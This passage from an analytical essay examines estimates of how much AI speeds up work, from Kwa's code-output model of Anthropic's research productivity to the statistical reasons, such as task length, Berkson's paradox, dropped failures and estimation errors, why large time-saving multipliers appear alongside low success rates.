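| 1.5 | 5.7x | 70% | 2.86x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |

The last column barely changes, even though σ mattered a lot in the estimates of economic growth. METR's *Uplift is insensitive to σ, assuming ~8× code output* explains that two effects cancel. When σ is low, researchers move away from coding, so coding must have become much more than eight times as fast to produce eight times as much code. That pushes the estimate up. But extra code is worth less when other work limits progress, which pushes the estimate down. When σ is high, both effects reverse.

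An approximation for σ near 1 shows where they balance:

ln U ≈ w ln C + w(1 − w) × [(ln C)²/2 − ln C] × (σ − 1).

The −ln C in the brackets comes from the shift in time, and the squared term comes from the change in what extra code is worth. They are equal in size when ln C is 2, which means code output rises by a factor of e², or about 7.4. A factor of eight is close to this, so raising σ by 0.1 changes total output by only about 0.2%.

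The result still depends heavily on w, which nobody has measured at Anthropic. The model also doesn't work for every σ. If coding and other work were useful only in fixed proportions (σ = 0), researchers could at most double their code output, however fast coding became. At σ = 0.3, they would now spend only 3.5% of their time coding, which Kwa finds implausible.

### Objections to the model

Kwa discusses three ways in which the true gain could be below 2x.

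AI may use more lines of code to do the same job. Among ten developers in METR's first trial, finished changes had between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many added lines when AI was allowed, with a central estimate of 1.83. Dividing the eightfold increase in code per person at Anthropic by 1.83 leaves 4.4 times as much code and a total output of about 2.1x. Kwa doubts that verbosity explains much more than this. Code per person rose from 2.5 times the baseline in late 2025 to 5.8 times in early 2026 and 8 times a quarter later, but the newer models didn't seem much wordier than the older ones.

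Much of the new code may be barely useful because it comes from Cadillac tasks. For example, people at METR have built a tool to draw the dependencies between a project's tasks, and have redone a project's whole statistical method for one sanity check. Kwa also tried a version of the model in which AI speeds up low-stakes code far more than high-stakes code. If coding time was split equally between the two before AI, eight times as much code implies multipliers of 22.6 for low-stakes code and 2.8 for high-stakes code, and a total output of 2.5x. Other plausible splits give 2.3x to 2.7x.

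Researchers may spend too much time writing code because it has become more fun, or because they overestimate how much AI helps. Under the model, their choice would still count as evidence that the code is valuable.

These problems can add up. Nate Rush, also of METR, commented that if AI code is 1.5 times as long and about half of it has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5 times. At σ = 1, this gives a total output of 1.6x. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5x, but it could be higher if AI also speeds up other work. A 1.3x speed-up on everything except coding would raise the simple estimate from 2.8x to 3.2x.

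Anthropic said in April that AI had fallen well short of doubling its overall pace of progress. That doesn't contradict Kwa, because progress also needs computing power. Kwa cites a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which the pace is proportional to researchers' output raised to the power 0.55, so multiplying output by 2.83 multiplies the pace by 1.77.

### Forty-five times as much code

In October 2026 Anthropic published a much larger figure in the documents for its stock market listing. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, engineers contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

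Kwa's note predates this figure. The following results are a new calculation using Kwa's equations with C = 45 and w kept at one half, not estimates by Kwa or Anthropic.

| σ | Coding multiplier | Share of time now spent coding | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 550x | 4% | 3.7x |
| 0.7 | 116x | 19% | 4.9x |
| 1 | 45x | 50% | 6.7x |
| 1.5 | 27x | 84% | 9.6x |
| 2 | 23x | 96% | 12.2x |

Total output now varies by more than a factor of three, because 45 is far above 7.4 and the two effects no longer cancel. Near σ = 1, raising σ by 0.1 increases total output by about 9%. At σ = 1, the estimate would also fall from 6.7x to 3.6x if the share of time spent coding before AI were one-third instead of one-half.

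All of the rows are hard to believe. Kwa considered a coding multiplier above 23 implausible for the second quarter. Applying the same limit to the third quarter would rule out values of σ below about 2. In the remaining rows, researchers spend nearly all their time on code and produce at least 12 times as much research. A more likely explanation is that the kind of code changed as the amount grew 45-fold.

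The two measures may count different things. The eightfold figure covers lines that engineers merged. The later figure counts contributions, but Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that Anthropic doesn't define a contribution, which could be a line, a change or a group of changes. Anthropic also doesn't make clear how much of the code reaches production without further human work. If the later figure includes scripts and experiments that nobody merged, it would be much larger for the same amount of finished software.

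The baseline is probably not the problem, since code per engineer was roughly constant from 2021 to 2024. But if the measures are the same, output rose 5.6-fold in one quarter, after rising 2.3-fold and 1.4-fold in the two quarters before. Such a jump is possible, and Business Standard also reports that Anthropic's internal Claude use, valued at customer prices, grew more than 250-fold between January and September. Both code figures are averages, so a few people running large teams of agents could account for much of the increase.

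Discounting the code changes the answer a lot. If Rush's allowances for verbosity and low-value code applied here, they would cut 45 to about 15. Total output would then be 3.9x at σ = 1, and between 3.2x and 4.7x for σ from 0.5 to 2. The right discount could be larger, because code that takes almost no effort to write can be worth writing even if it has very little value.

METR published an 11-week outside investigation of Anthropic in November. As The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports, staff with access to the most capable internal model said they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Yet benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen only 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of this acceleration to AI.

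By Greenblatt's formula, total outputs of 3.7x, 6.7x and 12.2x would make progress about 2.0, 2.8 and 4.0 times as fast. The measured 1.9x is closest to the lowest estimate, but it averages over a year in which engineers mostly produced far less code than in the third quarter, and AI was already helping before October 2025. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions. In a response printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish wrote that AI is speeding up the company's research, but that it is hard to tell exactly how much.

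## Why large multipliers and low success appear together

In Anthropic's January data, the average multiplier is 9 for high-school-level prompts and 12 for college-level ones. The success rate is 70% for prompts below high-school level and 66% for college-level ones. AI may really save more time on hard work, but other things can produce the same numbers. Long tasks have more time to save and more chances to fail. People may skip the tasks that AI does neither quickly nor reliably. Researchers may leave out failed attempts, or rely on time estimates whose errors make the multiplier and the success rate look related when they aren't.

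### Long tasks

Claude estimated that software and personal requests each take people about 15 minutes with AI, but that the software requests would take 3.3 hours by hand and the personal ones 1.8. If the time with AI stays at 15 minutes, doubling the time a task takes by hand doubles its multiplier, even if the AI is no better at long tasks.

Long tasks also fail more often, because they have more steps that can go wrong. Suppose the time with AI is always 15 minutes and success follows METR's curve, with a time horizon of two hours and b = 1:

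| Time without AI | Multiplier | Success rate | Effective multiplier with retries | Effective multiplier with redoing by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 2x | 80% | 1.6x | 1.4x |
| 1 hour | 4x | 67% | 2.7x | 1.7x |
| 2 hours | 8x | 50% | 4.0x | 1.6x |
| 4 hours | 16x | 33% | 5.3x | 1.4x |
| 8 hours | 32x | 20% | 6.4x | 1.2x |

Here, task length causes both the large multipliers and the low success, without anyone choosing the tasks or misjudging how long they take. If people retry until the AI succeeds, it still helps most on long tasks, but the effective multiplier cannot exceed 8 (the two-hour horizon divided by 15 minutes). If they redo failures by hand, AI helps most on tasks of about an hour.

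Task length could explain the whole gap in multipliers between easy and hard prompts. If a task takes 15 minutes with AI, a multiplier of 9 means it would take 2.25 hours without AI, and a multiplier of 12 means three hours. But success on Claude.ai falls by only about one percentage point for each extra hour, so the extra 45 minutes account for less than one point of the four-point drop. Prompts below high-school level are probably shorter still, which might raise length's share to about one point. The rest of the drop must come from something else, such as the specialist knowledge a task needs.

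The 15 minutes may also look more constant than it is, because the transcripts leave out most of the checking that people do after the chat. Suppose checking adds 10% of the time the task would take without AI. The multiplier would then rise from 2.9 for a one-hour task to 7.6 for an eight-hour one, instead of from 4 to 32.

The multiplier can be larger on harder work even when people don't choose the tasks. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* randomly assigned who used AI and found that AI saved time only on the difficult tasks.

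### When it pays to try AI

In real use, people decide whether a task is worth giving to AI at all. Suppose they try once and redo the task by hand if the AI fails. The expected time is then A + (1 − p)H, so trying AI saves time on average if

A + (1 − p)H < H.

Subtracting (1 − p)H from both sides leaves A < pH. Since m is H/A, dividing by A gives

p × m > 1.

An AI that succeeds 10% of the time is therefore worth trying if it is more than ten times as fast as working by hand. The same rule applies to people who retry until they succeed, because their expected time, A/p, is less than H only when p × m is greater than 1.

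GPT-4o fails this test on GDPval, and we can see this only because Patwardhan and colleagues gave every model the same tasks. Professionals who knew how GPT-4o would perform would have done the tasks without AI, so a record of AI use would not include those tasks.

This choice can create a link between large multipliers and low success. Imagine nine equally common types of task, one for each combination of three multipliers and three success rates. By construction, the two are unrelated. The middle columns give p × m:

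| Success rate | m = 2 | m = 5 | m = 20 | Average multiplier, tasks worth trying | Average effective multiplier, failures redone by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2 | 0.5 | 2 | 20x | 1.05x |
| 40% | 0.8 | 2 | 8 | 12.5x | 1.4x |
| 80% | 1.6 | 4 | 16 | 9x | 2.6x |

Across all nine types, the average multiplier is 9 at every success rate. Three types have a p × m below 1, so people who follow the rule do them by hand. Among the other six, the average multiplier is 20 where the AI usually fails and 9 where it usually succeeds, and the correlation between m and p is about −0.46. The effective multiplier is highest where success is likely, but someone who saw only those six types might think that AI helps most with the work it is worst at.

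Statisticians call this Berkson's paradox, or collider bias. A collider is a variable that two others influence. Here, it is the decision to try AI. Griffith, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity*, give the example of a prestigious school that selects pupils for academic and sporting ability. The two abilities are almost uncorrelated in the general population but strongly negatively correlated among the pupils, because a child weak at one had to be good at the other to get in. Elwert and Winship (2014), in *Endogenous Selection Bias*, warn that the problem can be hard to recognise in practice.

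The correlation is negative because a large multiplier can make up for a low success rate when people decide whether to use AI. If they instead had two separate standards, and used AI only when m was at least 5 and p was at least 40%, the four remaining types would show no correlation.

The effect is also weaker if people are bad at judging which tasks are worth trying with AI. If they try AI on half of the tasks that aren't worth it, the average multipliers become about 11.8, 10.4 and 9, instead of 20, 12.5 and 9. Real users do seem to judge badly, at least on small tasks. In *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion*, people expected AI to save time on 18 of the 24 tasks, but it did so significantly on only three. People who disliked having to think expected larger savings. Experience with AI did not predict how far off people's expectations were.

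### How much the choice of tasks explains

The rule excludes very little at the success rates in Anthropic's data. At the API's average success rate of 49%, it requires a multiplier of only 2.0, while the observed multiplier is about 20. For software requests, which succeed 61% of the time, it requires 1.6x and the observed multiplier is 13.2x. For personal requests, which succeed 78% of the time, the required multiplier is 1.3x and the observed one is 7.2x.

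A rough calculation shows that the rule can explain little of the gap between easy and hard prompts. The rule requires a multiplier of at least 1.43x at a 70% success rate and 1.52x at 66%. Suppose the multipliers of all possible tasks follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, centred on about 6x, with four-fifths of them between 2x and 20x. After the tasks below each cutoff are removed, the average multiplier is about 10x in both cases. The two averages differ by less than 1%, compared with the 33% gap in Anthropic's data.

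Set-up costs make people more selective. If preparation takes S minutes that the transcript doesn't show, the rule becomes

p × m > 1 + S/A.

Someone who prepares for 15 minutes before a 15-minute chat needs a multiplier of about 2.9 to break even at a 70% success rate. But if easy and hard tasks need the same preparation, their break-even multipliers still differ by only 6%, which is too little to explain much.

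Preparation could explain the gap if it took much longer for hard tasks. With 30 minutes of preparation for easy prompts and an hour for hard ones, the cutoffs would be 4.3x and 7.6x. On the same bell curve, the average multipliers would be about 13 and 17, a gap as large as Anthropic's. But an hour of preparation for a 15-minute chat seems unusual, so preparation probably explains only a small part of the gap.

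Businesses that use the API may spend more time on set-up because they have to write software first. If that takes 100 hours and the software handles 1,000 requests, set-up adds six minutes to each request. With five minutes of recorded time and a 49% success rate, a request would need a multiplier of 4.5 to be worthwhile. That is higher than 2.0, but still far below 20.

The rule also assumes that people would otherwise do the task by hand. METR's analysis of coding transcripts cites an internal Anthropic survey in which 27% of Claude-assisted work would not have been done without Claude. For such work, the person compares the time with AI to what the result is worth. If a finished task is worth only a tenth of the time it would take by hand, using AI is worthwhile only when the multiplier is at least about 14 at a 70% success rate, or 15 at 66%. People would then be very selective about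 which tasks they use AI for, but even if all tasks were like this, the average multiplier on the bell curve would be only about 4% higher at 66% than at 70%.

These calculations use average success rates, but a single O\*NET task may include requests that almost always succeed and others that almost never do. The paradox could be strong among those requests. But it can't explain much of the gap between levels of schooling, because their average success rates are so close.

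### Leaving out failed attempts

A researcher who measures speed only on successful attempts keeps the hard tasks that went well and drops the time people lost on the rest. The effect is larger if failed attempts also take longer, as they may when people spend a while trying to correct the AI. Suppose people make ten attempts at an easy task and ten at a hard one:

| | Easy task | Hard task |
|---|---|---|
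| Time without AI | 1 hour | 4 hours |
| Successful attempts | 9, at 10 minutes each | 5, at 20 minutes each |
| Failed attempts | 1, at 30 minutes | 5, at 60 minutes each |
| Multiplier, successes only | 6x | 12x |
| Multiplier, all time divided among the successes | 4.5x | 3x |

With failures included, the hard task is a worse use of AI than the easy one, even though counting only the successes makes it look twice as good.

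The filter matters little when nearly everyone succeeds, as in *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion*, but it matters more in the trial of AI design tools, where about a quarter of participants never finished the hardest task.

Anthropic's chat multipliers include failed conversations, so they can count unusable work as time saved. Excluding tasks with low success rates only partly solves this, because the remaining O\*NET tasks still include many failed conversations. Discounting each multiplier by the success rate is a better correction, but it assumes that a failed attempt takes no longer than a successful one.

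Filtering can also make the multiplier too small. If researchers took H from the human times on METR's time-horizon tasks, which mostly leave out people who failed, they would underestimate H most on the tasks that people often fail.

### Errors in the estimated times

Task length is the time a task takes without AI, and the multiplier is that time divided by the time with AI. An error in estimating the time without AI can therefore make task length and the multiplier look related. Suppose two jobs each take two hours by hand and 24 minutes with AI, a multiplier of 5. If Claude estimates that one takes an hour by hand and the other takes four, their multipliers appear to be 2.5 and 10. The job with the longer estimate appears to have four times the speed-up of the other, though both take the same time by hand and with AI.

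Medical researchers face the same problem when they compare a patient's improvement with how ill the patient was at first. *Proportional Recovery After Stroke* explains that an error in the first measurement also affects any change calculated from it.

Even without measurement errors, the correlation between a starting value and a percentage change is easy to misread. *Testing the relation between percentage change and baseline value* (Tu, 2016) considers two unrelated measurements with the same average and spread. The percentage change between them has an expected correlation of about 0.71 with the first measurement. The statistician Karl Pearson warned about such spurious correlations between ratios in 1897. Time saved, 1 − A/H, is also a percentage change, with H as the starting value.

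For AI, however, this correlation could be real. If A is unrelated to H, people spend no longer with AI on long tasks than on short ones, so they save a larger share of the time on long tasks. A positive correlation isn't evidence of anything more than that.

In one of Tu's examples, the choice of benchmark reverses the conclusion. Surgeons treated 47 gum lesions, and the deeper ones appeared to shrink by a larger percentage, with a correlation of 0.35. This was statistically significant when tested against zero, the usual benchmark. But if lesions tended to shrink by the same percentage regardless of depth, the expected correlation would be 0.63. The observed value was well below that, so the deeper lesions had actually improved by a smaller percentage.

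Tu suggests comparing how much each measurement varies relative to its average. If AI cut every task by the same percentage, A would vary as much as H in relative terms. In Anthropic's example, H is 1.8 times as long for software requests as for personal ones, while A is about the same. If the estimates of A are right, this suggests that longer tasks have larger percentage savings. Two kinds of request are too few for a proper test, and Tu found that measurement errors make the test less reliable.

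Shared errors are less of a concern for the rise from 9x to 12x, because Anthropic sorted those prompts by schooling instead of length. But Claude estimates both the schooling and the times from the same transcript. If technical language makes a request seem to need more schooling and more time than it does, harder prompts will appear to have larger multipliers, unless the error raises A in the same proportion as H.

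Anthropic also averages at least 100 conversations for each O\*NET task in this comparison, which removes most of the random error. But averaging doesn't correct the estimates if Claude misjudges a whole kind of work. For instance, if the curriculum work in Anthropic's first study takes two hours by hand instead of 4.5, the overestimate makes the task look much longer than it is and raises its multiplier from 11 to 25.

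Compression makes short jobs look longer and long jobs look shorter, which has the opposite effect on the multipliers. The ticket test can't show which effect is stronger in chat data.

Both kinds of error also affect how quickly success seems to fall with task length. Random errors mix some short and long tasks together, so the fall looks too gradual. Compression fits the same fall into a narrower range of hours, so it looks too steep.

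### Which studies overstate the speed-up

Records of AI use leave out tasks that AI would do slowly or badly, so they tend to overstate the speed-up, as METR notes of Claude conversations. METR's second trial tends to understate the speed-up because it lacks tasks that developers didn't want to do without AI.

The nine types of task can illustrate the size of these differences. Suppose there is one job of each type, and each takes an hour by hand. People use AI on the six jobs where it pays and redo failures by hand. All nine jobs then take 6.75 hours instead of nine, a speed-up of 1.33x. Different methods would give very different results for the same jobs, even with perfect time estimates:

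| What the researchers count | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| All nine jobs, including redone work | 1.33x |
| A trial without the two jobs on which AI saves the most time | 1.15x |
| The six jobs tried with AI, including redone work | 1.6x |
| The same six, with failed work credited as nothing and redone work left out | 3.1x |
| The same six, successful attempts only | 4.7x |
| The same six, with every attempt credited in full and redone work left out | 5.7x |

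Anthropic's chat multipliers are closest to the last row, and METR's transcript estimates are closest to the 3.1x row. Most of the difference between 1.33x and 5.7x comes from how the researchers treat failures. Leaving out the three jobs that people do by hand raises the speed-up only from 1.33x to 1.6x.

The real studies have several of these problems at once:

| Source | Main problems | Average multiplier | Gap between easy and hard tasks |
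|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, chat data | Users choose the tasks, later checking is missing, and estimates of H are compressed | Probably too high | Missing checks probably widen it and compression narrows it |
| METR, second trial | Developers withhold or abandon tasks they don't want to do by hand | Probably too low | Probably too small |
| METR, coding transcripts | Users choose the tasks, and the judge tends to overestimate H | Probably too high | Not measured |
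| Patwardhan and colleagues, ratios that include review | Reviewers are new to the task, but the time to write the request is missing | Could be too high or too low | Not measured |
| *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion* | Wrong answers are removed, but there are few of them | Little effect | Little effect |

Missing tasks can also distort what a study shows about the tasks that remain. Griffith and colleagues distinguish selection that only prevents a result from applying elsewhere from collider bias, which can make causal conclusions wrong even within the sample. In the nine-type example, the negative correlation comes from which tasks are in the record, not from a trade-off within any task. Making the AI more reliable on a task with a 10% success rate would not reduce that task's multiplier of 20.

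### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Random assignment across all of a person's tasks would remove the effect of choice. People would list their work for a period before deciding where to use AI, and a random draw would determine which tasks they did with it. The list would have to include the tasks they would hate to do by hand and the ones they would never give to AI. In the nine-type example, the measured multiplier would then average 9 at every success rate.

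METR's experience suggests that many developers would refuse to do half their work without AI, though they might accept losing it on a tenth of their tasks. If task times vary equally with and without AI, a trial with that split would need about 2.8 times as many tasks as an even split to reach the same precision. Some developers would probably still keep their longest tasks out of the trial.

Researchers could test how much length contributes by comparing easy and hard tasks that take the same time by hand. Any difference in their multipliers must then come from the time taken with AI. If the gap in multipliers disappeared, length would be enough to explain it.

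With logs of abandoned attempts, researchers could measure how often AI use ends without a result. The logs would need to link every attempt at a job, including attempts in a new conversation or with another model, and record whether the person eventually finished the job with AI, did it by hand or gave up. Researchers could then measure success per job instead of per conversation.

Comparing effective multipliers would also require knowing how long people spend on failures, including checking and repairs after the chat ends. This would show whether people mostly retry, make a small correction or start again by hand, which determines whether software or personal requests have the larger effective multiplier.

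Errors in H are easier to test. Researchers could use one estimate to sort tasks by length and another to calculate the multiplier, so that a random error in the first would not affect the second. Two AI models might make the same mistakes, so at least one set of times should come from people who did the work. METR has also suggested checking its transcript method against a randomised trial, to see whether the transcript multipliers predict the measured speed-up.
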